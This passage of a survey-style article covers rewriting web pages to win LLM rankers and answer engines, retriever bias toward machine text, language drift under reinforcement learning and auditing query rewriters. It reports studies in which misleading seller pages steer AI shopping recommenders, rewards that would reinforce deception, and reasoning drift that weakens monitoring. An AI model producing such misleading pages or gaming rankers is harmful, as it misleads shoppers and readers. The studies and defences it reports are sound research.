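The researchers made the preference pairs without human-written documents. In the static method, a model writes a page for a query and then revises it five times. The ranker orders the revisions, and the top and bottom ones form a pair. In the dynamic method, five copies of the model compete for 30 rounds, each revising its page using earlier rankings. The top and bottom pages from one early round form the pair, along with the ranking history given to the model. Each method gives one pair per query, or about 450 in all.

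The test used 50 new queries. Every competitor started from the same short passage, which human annotators had judged relevant, and revised it over 30 rounds. The trained agent faced four untrained opponents, either copies of its own base model or a mixture of other models. All the models had fewer than ten billion parameters. The ranker was E5, a vector-based retriever, in a version trained without relevance labels. These are the shares of rounds that the trained agent and its most successful opponent won:

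| Base model and training data | Against other models | Best opponent | Against copies of itself | Best opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, static | 29% | 20% | 58% | 17% |
| Mistral, dynamic | 60% | 11% | 75% | 10% |
| Gemma, dynamic | 34% | 19% | 54% | 15% |
| Llama, dynamic | 24% | 24% | 59% | 14% |
| Qwen, dynamic | 33% | 18% | 49% | 16% |

An agent would win 20% of rounds by chance. Identical opponents split their wins, which makes the trained agent look better in the last two columns, but the Mistral agent also won 72% to 74% of rounds against a single opponent. Dynamic data doubled its win rate against other models, so the agent had to learn how to respond to rivals as well as what the ranker rewards.

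Much of the advantage depended on the ranker. The Mistral agent trained on E5 won only 27% to 29% of rounds when the ranker was a supervised version of E5, another vector-based retriever called Contriever, or BM25. An agent trained on Contriever transferred better, winning 44% to 58% of rounds with the other three rankers.

### What the winning documents gave readers

Mordo and colleagues measured faithfulness as, roughly, the share of a revised page's sentences that follow from the original. In a separate one-round test based on an earlier student competition, the trained Mistral agent scored 0.41, compared with 0.35 for the untrained model and 0.79 for the students. Most of the agent's sentences therefore did not follow from the page it was revising, though they could still be true. The measure also doesn't detect omissions, so a kettle page that dropped the instruction to rinse would not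 score lower.

Documents can rank well without this loss. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, not trained on rankings, rose slightly further in the rankings than the trained Mistral agent in the same test and scored 0.94 for faithfulness. For a publisher who cares about content, using a larger model may be better than training a small one on rankings.

The most useful evidence comes from crowd workers, who judged whether pages from the first and last rounds were relevant to the query. Three workers judged each page, and its grade is the number of them, from 0 to 3, who found it relevant. In the first round, the trained agent's pages averaged 2.73 and an untrained opponent's averaged 1.83, so training on rankings produced pages that people also found more relevant. Oddly, the paper gives these same two averages for all three competitions it examined, even though one used a differently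 trained agent.

By round 30, the judges no longer saw a difference in quality between the publishers' pages, although the ranker still strongly favoured the dynamically trained agent. Against copies of itself, the agent won 72% of the final rounds with an average page score of 2.23, compared with 2.30 for its opponent. Against other models, it won 66% with an average of 2.80, compared with 2.77.

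The competition had helped the untrained opponent, whose pages improved in every setting. But the starting passages had already convinced all three of their annotators, equivalent to a grade of 3 on this scale, so the grade of 2.23 gives no sign that 30 rounds of editing made the pages better. It doesn't prove that the editing made them worse either, because fresh judges would probably have marked some of the starting passages lower.

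### Getting cited by answer engines

Answer engines such as ChatGPT and Perplexity write a reply and cite a few pages. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means rewriting pages so that these engines cite them or give them more space. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in a 2024 study. They tried changes such as adding quotations and statistics or using a more authoritative tone, and reported that several increased the number of words an engine devoted to a page.

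Puerto and colleagues tested these changes on about 1,900 queries in six areas, including shopping, news and debates. They measured how early the answer cited the page, because an engine can write more about a page without ranking it higher. Only three of 54 combinations of method and area produced a significant gain with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest gain was 0.36 places, while moving an unedited page to the top of the list the model read gained 2.77 places in the same area. Gains also shrank as more publishers adopted a method, which is consistent with the kettle example.

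In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) got much larger effects by learning what raises a page's visibility in each engine. For every query, their system, AutoGEO, takes the two retrieved pages with the largest difference in visibility, and a language model explains the difference. AutoGEO merges thousands of these explanations into rules, such as covering a topic comprehensively. The team then used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite pages. The reward is the sum of the rewritten page's visibility, the share of rules it follows and a score for keeping the original's key points.

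Each query had five pages, so an average page started with about 20% of the answer. On research questions with a Gemini engine, the trained rewriter raised this to 38.5%, and a much larger model prompted with the rules raised it to 43.8%. These gains come from rewriting one page while the other four stay the same. Shares of an answer can't add up to more than 100%, so if all five publishers used AutoGEO, the average would return to about 20%.

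Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the answers stay as good as before holds for the Gemini engine. With Claude 3 Haiku, however, precision (one of their measures of how faithful an answer is to its sources) fell from 96.5% to about 85% on the research questions. It also fell on a second set of general questions, though the prompted version raised it on shopping questions. The average gain in visibility does not show these differences, and a publisher has no reason to look for them.

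The two studies disagree partly because their methods are allowed to change different amounts of a page. In *Humanity's Last Choice*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a method allowed to rewrite a whole page isn't comparable with one allowed only to add a sentence. They propose that benchmarks state which edits are allowed and measure visibility separately from how well the engine does its task.

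Field data suggest that most of the competition for citations happens before the engine reads any page. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) collected 468,037 citations from 90 days of answers to commercial questions. Pages with an FAQ block had 18% more citations than pages without one, but this was because popular websites use these blocks more. The difference disappeared among pages of the same website. Pages whose titles and paragraphs matched users' questions did earn more citations.

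ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. Whether the search retrieved a page explained 32% of the variation in citations within a website, while the page's measured properties explained 2.8%. ChatGPT also writes new search queries for each answer, so publishers are trying to match queries from a rewriter they can't see. These results are correlations, but they fit Puerto and colleagues' finding that a document's position matters more than how polished its text is.

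### When misleading pages win

In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured harm to the shopper instead of visibility. They built 600 shopping requests with firm requirements, such as a feature that must come with the cheapest plan, and picked products that were a poor fit. GPT-5.5 then wrote a seller's page for each product. Some versions were truthful, and others hid a limitation, claimed a feature the product lacked or were disguised as an independent buyer's guide. All the other sources were accurate.

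Truthful rewrites barely helped, raising the share of cases in which the poor product reached the top three by at most 2.3 percentage points across three open models. With a newer and larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the product reached the top three in 4.6% of cases after a truthful rewrite and 72.6% after a misleading one. The share of top recommendations that broke a firm requirement rose from 23.0% to 73.4%. GPT-5.5 also labeled which products fitted, with a human audit of 60 cases, so the exact percentages are less certain than the size of the gap.

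Nobody trained a rewriter in this experiment, but the results show that if a developer rewarded a model only for getting a poor product into the top three, almost all of the reward would come from misleading text, so training would reinforce it.

The best defence was to make the recommending model list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking. With Qwen3.6-27B, this cut the poor product's top-three rate from 78% to 39%, still far above the 8% for truthful pages. Asking the same model to justify its choices with citations raised the rate to 86%, perhaps because the misleading page contained convenient lines to cite.

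### Retrievers trained on a model's preferences

Developers also do the reverse and train the retriever to suit the language model that reads its results. Kim and Baek's Syntriever (2025) does this in two stages. First, a language model writes relevant and misleadingly similar passages for each query, and the retriever learns to tell them apart. The language model then compares passages the retriever found, and the retriever learns to reproduce those preferences, with a penalty for moving too far from its first-stage version. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), from the Chinese search company Baidu, also proposes aligning retrieval with the needs of the model that writes the answer.

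There is a good case for training a retriever on the answering model's preferences. If a person reads only the model's answer, the best passages are the ones that lead to a correct answer, and a retriever trained on similarity may miss them. But the passages a model prefers can differ from the ones that are useful. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT favours websites already familiar to it, and that brand names changed how it ranked products with identical facts. A retriever trained on such choices could learn to favour famous brands, and the answering model would then rarely receive evidence for the others.

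Training on correct answers instead of stated preferences avoids some of this, but it requires questions with known answers. Another concern is that the machine-written passages in Syntriever's first stage may teach a retriever to favour machine-written text in general.

### Whether search favours machine-written text

Several studies from 2024 reported that retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. They called this source bias and suggested that it was built into neural retrievers. Later work confirms the measurements but not that explanation.

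Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original result, then noticed that all four retrievers tested had been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. Retrievers without that training had no consistent preference between human and machine text. On a set of scientific claims, Contriever scored 27.7 for human-written passages and 22.7 for machine rewrites on a measure that counts only the top result. After training on MS MARCO, it scored 24.0 for the human-written passages and 31.0 for the rewrites. Training on machine-written passages also produced a strong preference for machine text, so systems like Syntriever risk developing the same bias.

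*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion using a different measure on 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. Retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text in almost all cases, while results for general-purpose retrievers were mixed, with some clearly favouring human text. The researchers trace the bias to the labels. Passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and slightly more specific than the rest of the collection, and machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to use fluency as a sign of relevance will therefore favour machine text.

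Fluency can explain only a small part of this bias, since the fluency measure, which is lower for more fluent text, had a correlation of about −0.03 with the retrievers' scores. Xion and Nejdl's own test of the fluency explanation gave results close to chance. But Huang, Bi and colleagues reduced the bias by removing the component of each passage's vector that separated relevant from irrelevant passages in this superficial way, which supports their broader account.

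The evidence for a preference for AI text is weaker in models that read or grade documents. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026), models seemed to answer better from machine-written versions of documents, but the advantage disappeared when the human and machine versions preserved the answer equally often. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that an LLM judge gave low grades slightly more often to machine-rewritten documents than to the originals. The claim that AI systems favour AI text is therefore too broad. It holds best for retrievers trained on relevance labels, and developers can change their preference by changing the training data.

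### When both sides adapt

A chain of programs can also favour machine-written text even if no single program in it does. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested BM25 and three other word-matching retrievers. The retrievers favoured human-written documents when people had written the queries, but favoured machine-written ones after GPT-4 rephrased the queries. These retrievers reward shared vocabulary, and a machine-written query shares more of it with a machine-written page. Adding a query rewriter to a search system could therefore push human-written pages down the results without any change to the retriever.

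Training each side on the other can strengthen this. Suppose a page has usefulness $a$ and machine-friendly style $m$, and a publisher has limited effort to divide between them, so that $a^2+m^2=1$. The ranker scores the page as $a+wm$, and the publisher chooses the mix with the highest score. The answering model's preference is $a+2m$. The ranker starts with $w=0$, from human labels, and its developers then retrain it on the model's preferences:

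| Weight on style, $w$ | Correlation of ranker and model | Page's ranking score | Usefulness to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 0.45 |

The correlation applies to a varied set of pages in which usefulness and style are unrelated. The numbers are invented, but the pattern requires only a model that rewards style and publishers who respond to rankings. The two programs agree more and the pages score higher, but the reader gets less than half the original value. An LLM judge that favors the same style would also rate the pages highly.

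Collecting people's judgements of the pages both before and after the programs adapt would reveal the decline. The same judges should rate the starting and final pages without knowing which is which, and also choose between winning and losing pages. If people agree with the ranker's order less often after retraining, while the answering model agrees with it more often, both programs are moving away from readers' preferences.

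Simple relevance labels may be too coarse for this. In some of Mordo and colleagues' competitions, almost every final page was relevant, so the labels could barely separate good pages from excellent ones. Asking people to carry out a task with the page would be more sensitive. A reader who has to descale a kettle will notice a missing step that someone checking only for relevance might overlook. The MS MARCO results also suggest that human labels can teach a preference for style, so some of the comparisons should use pages that give the same facts in different words.

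## Keeping text written for machines readable by people

Training a model on how a program responds to its output can push the model's wording away from ordinary human language, which researchers call language drift. The program may still handle the text well, but a person who can't understand a query the model has rewritten can't tell whether it still has the intended meaning.

An early example is a Google agent from 2017 that rewrote questions for a question-answering system called BiDAF. Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent*, studied its rewrites of about 12,000 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. One clue was "Gandhi was deeply influenced by this count who wrote 'War and Peace'". The dataset leaves out capitals and small words, so the agent received "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". Its top rewrite was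 "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?"

The clipped input doesn't explain this, because the same rewriter produced mostly well-formed questions before reinforcement learning. It then turned this clue into "Who influenced count wrote war?" That is easier to read, but it misstates the clue. It drops Gandhi and seems to ask who influenced the count rather than which count influenced Gandhi.

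The strange wording helped because BiDAF picks its answer out of short pieces of text, largely by matching words. Repeating "gandhi" gives it more chances to line the question up with a passage about Gandhi. Search engines have long done something similar by giving each word a weight such as

$$w=\mathrm{tf}\times\log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}}$$

where tf is how often the word appears, $N$ is the number of documents and df is the number of documents that contain it. The agent couldn't change how BiDAF weighted words, but it could repeat the informative ones and favour rarer ones. It also changed word forms, as in "influence" for "influenced", which raises the chance of a match. Search engines get the same effect by stemming, which reduces words to a common root. The agent even turned "dense" into "densey". BiDAF reads words partly by their letters, so it could still use the invented form.

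Buck and colleagues concluded that the agent had rediscovered classic search techniques. They thought BiDAF's task was mostly to rank snippets of text, and that nothing in the reward favoured human language. After reinforcement learning, 99.8% of the rewrites began with "What is name", when only nine had done so before. They guessed that this was because almost every answer is the name of something. The top rewrites alone beat the original clues by only about 2% on the test set. The full system did much better by trying many rewrites and choosing among the answers.

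### Three kinds of drift

A sentence can drift without looking strange. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied a game in which a speaker model sees two pictures and describes one of them, and a listener has to pick the right one. They distinguish three kinds of drift:

- Structural drift is a loss of grammar or fluency. One speaker wrote "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the last word.
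- Semantic drift is a change in what words literally mean. Another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" for the ground.
- Pragmatic drift is a gap between what a person would take from a message and what the machine listener takes from it. One speaker wrote "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the machine listener picked correctly, because the two models had settled on some private meaning.

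The researchers trained each speaker together with a machine listener, then tested it with people as well. These are some of the success rates on the harder pairs of pictures, where guessing would score 50%:

| How the speaker learned | Machine listener | Human listener |
|---|---|---|
| From human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| From the game's reward only | 98% | 50% |
| From captions, then the reward | 82% | 62% |
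| From captions, then the reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| From captions and the reward together | 94% | 71% |
| From captions, then frozen, with a second part trained to choose among its captions | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that did best with its machine partner was useless to people. A team that measured only machine success would have picked it.

To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues made a speaker choose only from captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. As they let the reward change more parts of the two models, the speaker's success rate rose from 88% to 96% with the machine listener but fell from 92% to 88% with people. The decline is small, but nobody could have found it by reading the messages.

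The same thing could happen in search. Suppose a property site retrains its rewriter and ranker on each other until "sunny" retrieves mostly top-floor flats. A wheelchair user who reads the rewrite "sunny flat near the station" would see nothing wrong and would not know why the ground-floor flats had disappeared.

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, show how two models can swap the meanings of ordinary sentences. In their simplest game, an instructor sees a shape and sends either "push red" or "push blue", and an executor pushes a button. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the message that fits the shape, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor does what the message literally asks. If training starts with

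$$\theta_I+\theta_E<1$$

the executor ends up pushing blue whenever the message is "push red". With $\theta_E=0.6$ and $\theta_I=0.3$, for example, the executor starts out mostly right, but the instructor's stronger error pulls it the wrong way. The reward depends only on the button, so the swapped code earns full marks.

### Rewarding fluent English

A developer might try to prevent odd wording by rewarding normal wording. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) tested this in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* with two translation models. The first translated French into English, and the second translated that English into German. The translation reward depended only on the German, so the English could drift away from normal usage.

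The researchers then added a fluency reward, which was the probability that a separate language model gave to the English sentence. In some runs they also added a reward for grounding, meaning how well the English matched a photograph that the French sentence described. BLEU measures word overlap with a reference translation, from 0 to 100:

| Reward during joint training | English (BLEU) | German (BLEU) |
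|---|---|---|
| None (before joint training) | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| German and images | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| German and fluency | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| German, fluency and images | 23.7 | 27.9 |

One model, which got no reward for its English, used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 sentences where a person had written "child". The German was still correct because the second translator had learned the new meaning. The English messages, much like the rewrites in CoRe, also grew so long that Lee and colleagues had to cap their length.

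The fluency reward made the text mostly readable as English again, but some of the meaning was still lost. In one example, "an old man wearing a black jacket" lost the colour of the jacket. The model also overused very common words and quotation marks, which are frequent in the fluency model's training text. Adding images reduced these problems, and the researchers found no more swaps like "punk".

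Choosing a fluency model that suits the task matters at least as much as adding images, though. The fluency model in the table was trained on Wikipedia. When the researchers used one trained on image captions instead, fluency alone raised the English score to 25.1, higher than Wikipedia fluency and images combined. Adding images to the caption-trained model gained only about one more point. Choosing a suitable fluency model is also far easier than grounding when the text is a search query, which has no picture to match.

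Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried a different remedy in the same translation game. They copied the current model, the student, to create a teacher, which they trained briefly on the task. The teacher then wrote example sentences, and the student learned to imitate them for a limited number of steps. The improved student started the next round. A learner that sees only a little of its teacher's output tends to pick up the regular patterns and miss the quirks.

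This raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English as good as at the start. Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. However, the English began to deteriorate as soon as the rounds stopped and ordinary training resumed. Some sentences also remained fluent but wrong, especially ones with rare words.

### Whether drift is unavoidable

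Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that developers can't limit language drift without giving up reward. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. As with a rewritten query, no person has to approve the reasoning.

Write $z$ for the reasoning, $y$ for the answer and $P$ for the distribution of what people would write in reply to a prompt $x$. They define the language drift of a model $\pi$ as

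$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

This KL divergence has the opposite direction to the one in the KL-penalised objective. It averages over text that people would write instead of text that the model writes, so it is large when the model almost never produces text that people often write.

They prove three theorems:

1. RLVR puts no ceiling on drift. Over all training runs in which the reward never falls, $\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\infty$.
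2. Supervised fine-tuning does have a ceiling. Over all runs in which the fit to a fixed distribution of examples never gets worse, $\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\gamma$ for some finite $\gamma$.
3. Any limit on drift lowers the best reward a model can reach. If $R(\pi)$ is the expected reward, then for every limit $\varepsilon$ there is a looser limit $\delta>\varepsilon$ such that

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta}R(\pi)\;>\;\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\varepsilon}R(\pi)$$

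The proof of the first theorem uses a hypothetical model that always writes the least human-like reasoning possible and then the best answer. Mixing in more of this model never lowers the reward, but it increases the drift without limit. This shows that the reward doesn't prevent drift, but not that training will cause it.

The ceiling for supervised fine-tuning offers less protection than it seems to. It can be very high if the examples are far from human language. It also depends on the examples coming from a fixed source, but a developer who repeatedly fine-tunes a rewriter on its own best-scoring queries keeps changing that source.

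The third theorem sounds like bad news for anyone who wants readable text, but it depends heavily on the definition. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time. A model copies their reasoning exactly and then gives the right answer with probability $q$, whatever the reasoning was. With only two possible answers, its drift is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{q}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{1-q}$$

This is 0 at $q=0.8$, 0.43 at $q=0.99$ and 0.88 at $q=0.999$. It goes to infinity as $q$ approaches 1, so the theorem holds even though the reasoning never changes. Sullivan and Koller grant that the required drift can lie entirely in the answers, and that their theorems don't determine how much drift a practical level of reward requires.

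They reply that on a problem most people get wrong, a model that kept human reasoning would be attaching right answers to wrong arguments, so its words would no longer mean what they used to. But a model could instead write only the good arguments. Suppose 1% of people solve a problem, and a model learns to write solutions like theirs 99.9% of the time. Every solution is as readable as a person's, but the drift is 6.8, because the model has almost stopped making the usual mistakes. A model that wrote gibberish 99.9% of the time and copied people otherwise would have about the same drift, so a theorem about drift can't show that a high reward requires unreadable reasoning.

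The experiments are more informative about what happens in practice. The researchers trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using either RLVR or supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions. They then cut each model's reasoning off at various points, hid the question, and had three other language models guess the answer it was heading for. In the last two columns, a negative number means that the readers found the RLVR reasoning harder to follow:

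| Base model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Difference in readability, best versions | Difference in readability, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and RLVR mostly taught it to stop after giving its answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and their reasoning became harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller conclude that this drift comes from learning new tasks. Llama and Gemma models from separate RLVR runs also had more trouble reading each other's reasoning than the fine-tuned versions did, so a model with the same training may not make a good monitor.

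This is suggestive, but three models and one dataset are limited evidence, and no people took part. The test also penalises clear reasoning that leaves the final sum to the last line. The drift was also mild. In one example, Llama wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100" when $100 was the price of grooming it, which is confusing but still legible.

The researchers didn't test the third theorem, and the translation experiments suggest the opposite. Rewarding fluent English improved the German, and seeded iterated learning beat unrestricted training on both languages. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it concerns the best possible model, which real training rarely gets near. A limit on drift can help by keeping training away from bad solutions. The effect of readability on performance therefore needs to be measured for each system, and it may be positive.

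### What each safeguard costs

A KL penalty is the safeguard that takes the least extra work, because the reference model already exists. In the picture game, it raised success with people from 62% to 69%, still below the 78% from captions alone, and lowered success with the machine listener by three points. The penalty mostly fixed the grammar. One speaker trained with it wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical but false.

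Mixing human-written examples into training requires suitable text and a balance that is difficult to set. In the translation game, the English drifted when the human examples had a low weight. A high weight kept it stable, but the German scored 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) later found in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that the English still collapsed after about 150,000 steps, and that more weight only delayed this. It collapsed as the human examples and the task began to pull the model in opposite directions. The examples came from recorded talks and the task used image captions, so the English might have lasted longer with examples closer to the task. Combining human examples with seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse and gave the best English.

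A readability reward is easy to add, but it is another proxy reward that a model can exploit. The prefix "What is name" raised the fluency scores that a language model gave the Google agent's rewrites, so much that Buck and colleagues removed it before measuring fluency. A fluency reward could have encouraged the agent to use this odd prefix. Rewarding readability can also reduce performance, though the amount varies. Sullivan and Koller cite the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers discouraged it from mixing languages and got more readable reasoning but somewhat worse results.

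None of these three methods protects against private meanings. Stopping the two programs from adapting to each other helps. When Lazaridou and colleagues used a fixed listener that had learned from human captions, success with people rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with the KL penalty, though it fell slightly for the speaker that learned from captions and the reward together. Jacob and colleagues prove that sharing one executor between two instructors with opposite tasks prevents the swap in their simple game, provided that the instructors start out alike and the executor starts out more right than wrong, because the instructors' early errors then cancel out. Sharing also reduced drift in a complex strategy game. A search company could apply the same idea by having the retriever it trains with a rewriter also serve queries that people typed themselves.

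Another option is to freeze the language model and train only how the system chooses among its outputs. This gave the best result with people in the picture game, 86%. However, the system can never write anything the frozen model wouldn't have suggested. For a query rewriter, that rules out discoveries like the repeated "gandhi", but freezing the model seems a good default when people will read the text.

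#### Training against a weaker reader

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make solutions easy to check. When they trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely for correct answers to school mathematics problems, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was correct.

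Their alternative has three roles. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover earns reward for wrong solutions that convince it. After each round, the verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it. By the end, the helpful prover was much more accurate than the original model, and people could judge its solutions about as well as the original model's.

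However, it was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, scoring about 60% compared with 80%. The researchers call this difference a "legibility tax". The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A much smaller verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

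The method also needs problems with known answers, which most search requests and prompts don't have. Leaving the known answers out of the reward may not work. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, people became no better at judging its solutions, though the pilot study had design flaws. Even a solution that is easy to check can't show what the person left out of the question.

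#### Translating the text afterwards

A developer can also leave the model's writing style unconstrained and have a second model explain the result. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this, and Kim and Lee (2026) tried it in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for correctness alone, froze it, and trained a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. The translator lost reward if it changed the solver's answer or made a wrong answer especially convincing.

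The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game scored only 22.3%, but they point out that it had no separate space to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the gap. The method avoids the loss of accuracy but requires training and running a second model. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to read, so the benefit to human readers is still unproven.

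A translation's main weakness is that it may not describe what the first model did. It can keep the same answer but change the reasoning, and a search query has no single answer to compare. If a translator summarized DeepRetrieval's query with the added "Randomized Controlled Trial" as "studies of this drug", a pharmacist looking for case reports would approve the summary and miss those reports. An ordinary program can guard against this by showing, next to the translation, every term and filter in the final query that wasn't in the request.

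## Measuring whether the person's intent survived

A person who can read a rewritten query can catch a mistake in it, but a builder also needs to know how often mistakes happen and whether a new version makes more of them. Training scores can't show this, so someone has to compare a sample of outputs with what people wanted.

### Defining the errors

Suppose someone types "hotel porto two nights dog" into a travel site after a week of browsing beach resorts. They want a city stopover and will have a dog with them. A query rewriter can go wrong in several ways:

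| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The output serves a different need, even if the context suggested it | "dog-friendly beach resort near Porto" |
| Unsupported addition | Nothing in the request or context supports a new detail | "luxury dog-friendly hotel Porto two nights" |
| Dropped constraint | Something the person asked for is missing | "hotel Porto two nights" |
| Needless change | The request would have worked as typed | "accommodation in Porto for a two-night stay with a dog" |

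A needless change may do no harm, but it takes a risk for nothing.

The distinction between drift and unsupported additions comes from *WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of video search on the Chinese app WeChat. In its example, someone searches for "crepe cake" after looking for videos of people eating cake. Rewriting the search as "how to make crepe cake" is drift, because the person's older recipe searches support it but they don't want a recipe now. Rewriting it as "dairy-free crepe cake recipe" counts only as an unsupported addition, even though it also changes the task. Allowing only one label per rewrite makes drift look rarer than it is, so raters should mark every error that applies.

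The drift rate also depends on which requests it covers. WeFair's deployed model drifted on 5.36% of the requests that needed a rewrite. That figure excludes the requests the model should have left alone, and it rewrote about 47% of those.

### Collecting the ratings

The auditor should draw a random sample of recent requests and run the current model on them. Outputs from an earlier version or another model are not a substitute, because training changes which mistakes a model makes. Ren and colleagues, for instance, checked their LLM judge against people on 500 outputs from a different rewriter, so the judge's accuracy on their own model's outputs is uncertain.

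Raters need the original request and whatever context the model had. They should probably write down what they think the person wanted before they see the rewrite, since a fluent rewrite can make its interpretation of the request look obvious. They should also be able to answer "can't tell".

A checklist helps with long requests, because a rater who checks "Porto", "two nights" and "dog" separately will notice if the dog has been left out. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation that used one. The organisers split each request into parts, and assessors graded passages by how many parts they answered. But a model wrote the TREC requests by merging related queries, so there was no searcher to ask what each request meant.

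Raters shouldn't know which version produced an output. *RINI* (2026), a study of revised research proposals, hid this from its five annotators and settled the rubric in a 90-item pilot with a separate colleague. But each of its 1,080 items got only one annotation, so the ratings can't show how often two annotators would agree.

Raw agreement is misleading when errors are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

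$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose both raters flag the same 2% of outputs as drift, and each flags another 3% that the other passes. Each rater then flags 5% in total, and they agree on 94% of outputs. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.37. A team with numbers like these should rewrite its definitions before it collects more ratings.

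Individual raters are also inconsistent. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), which evaluates rewrites meant to reduce demographic bias in messages, repeated some items without telling the raters. They gave the same score both times in 54.2% of cases and came within one point in 86.1%.

The best rater is the person who made the request. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, asked 20 LinkedIn employees to rate machine-written summaries of their own job-seeking profiles. The summaries averaged 4.0 out of 5 for content and 4.05 for accuracy. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and the volunteers worked for the company that built the system, but they knew things about themselves that no hired rater could. A live site can do something similar by asking a small random share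 of users, right after a search, what they were looking for and whether they found it.

### How many outputs to check

If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen outputs has drifted, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 5.4% drift in 400 outputs, that is 2.2 points either side, or 3.2% to 7.6%.

An average can hide a serious problem with one type of request, so the audit should report separate rates for types such as ambiguous requests, requests with a firm constraint and requests that were already clear. Separate rates require more ratings. If only 40 of the 400 outputs involve a firm constraint and none of them drifted, the true rate for that type could still be as high as 7%. The auditor can sample rare types more heavily, then weight each type by its share of traffic to get the overall rate.

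Comparing two versions is harder still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

outputs. For a rise from 5% to 7%, that is about 2,200 per version, or 4,400 ratings.

Running both versions on the same requests can greatly reduce the sample needed, because on many requests either both versions will drift or neither will. Suppose both versions drift on 4% of requests, only the old one on another 1%, and only the new one on another 3%. The rates are still 5% and 7%, but about 780 requests, or 1,560 ratings, are enough.

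### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

An LLM judge could rate all those outputs cheaply, but its raw count will usually be wrong. Let $s$ be the share of drifted outputs that it catches and $f$ the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. If it flags a share $o$ of all outputs, the corrected drift rate is

$$\hat d=\frac{o-f}{s-f}$$

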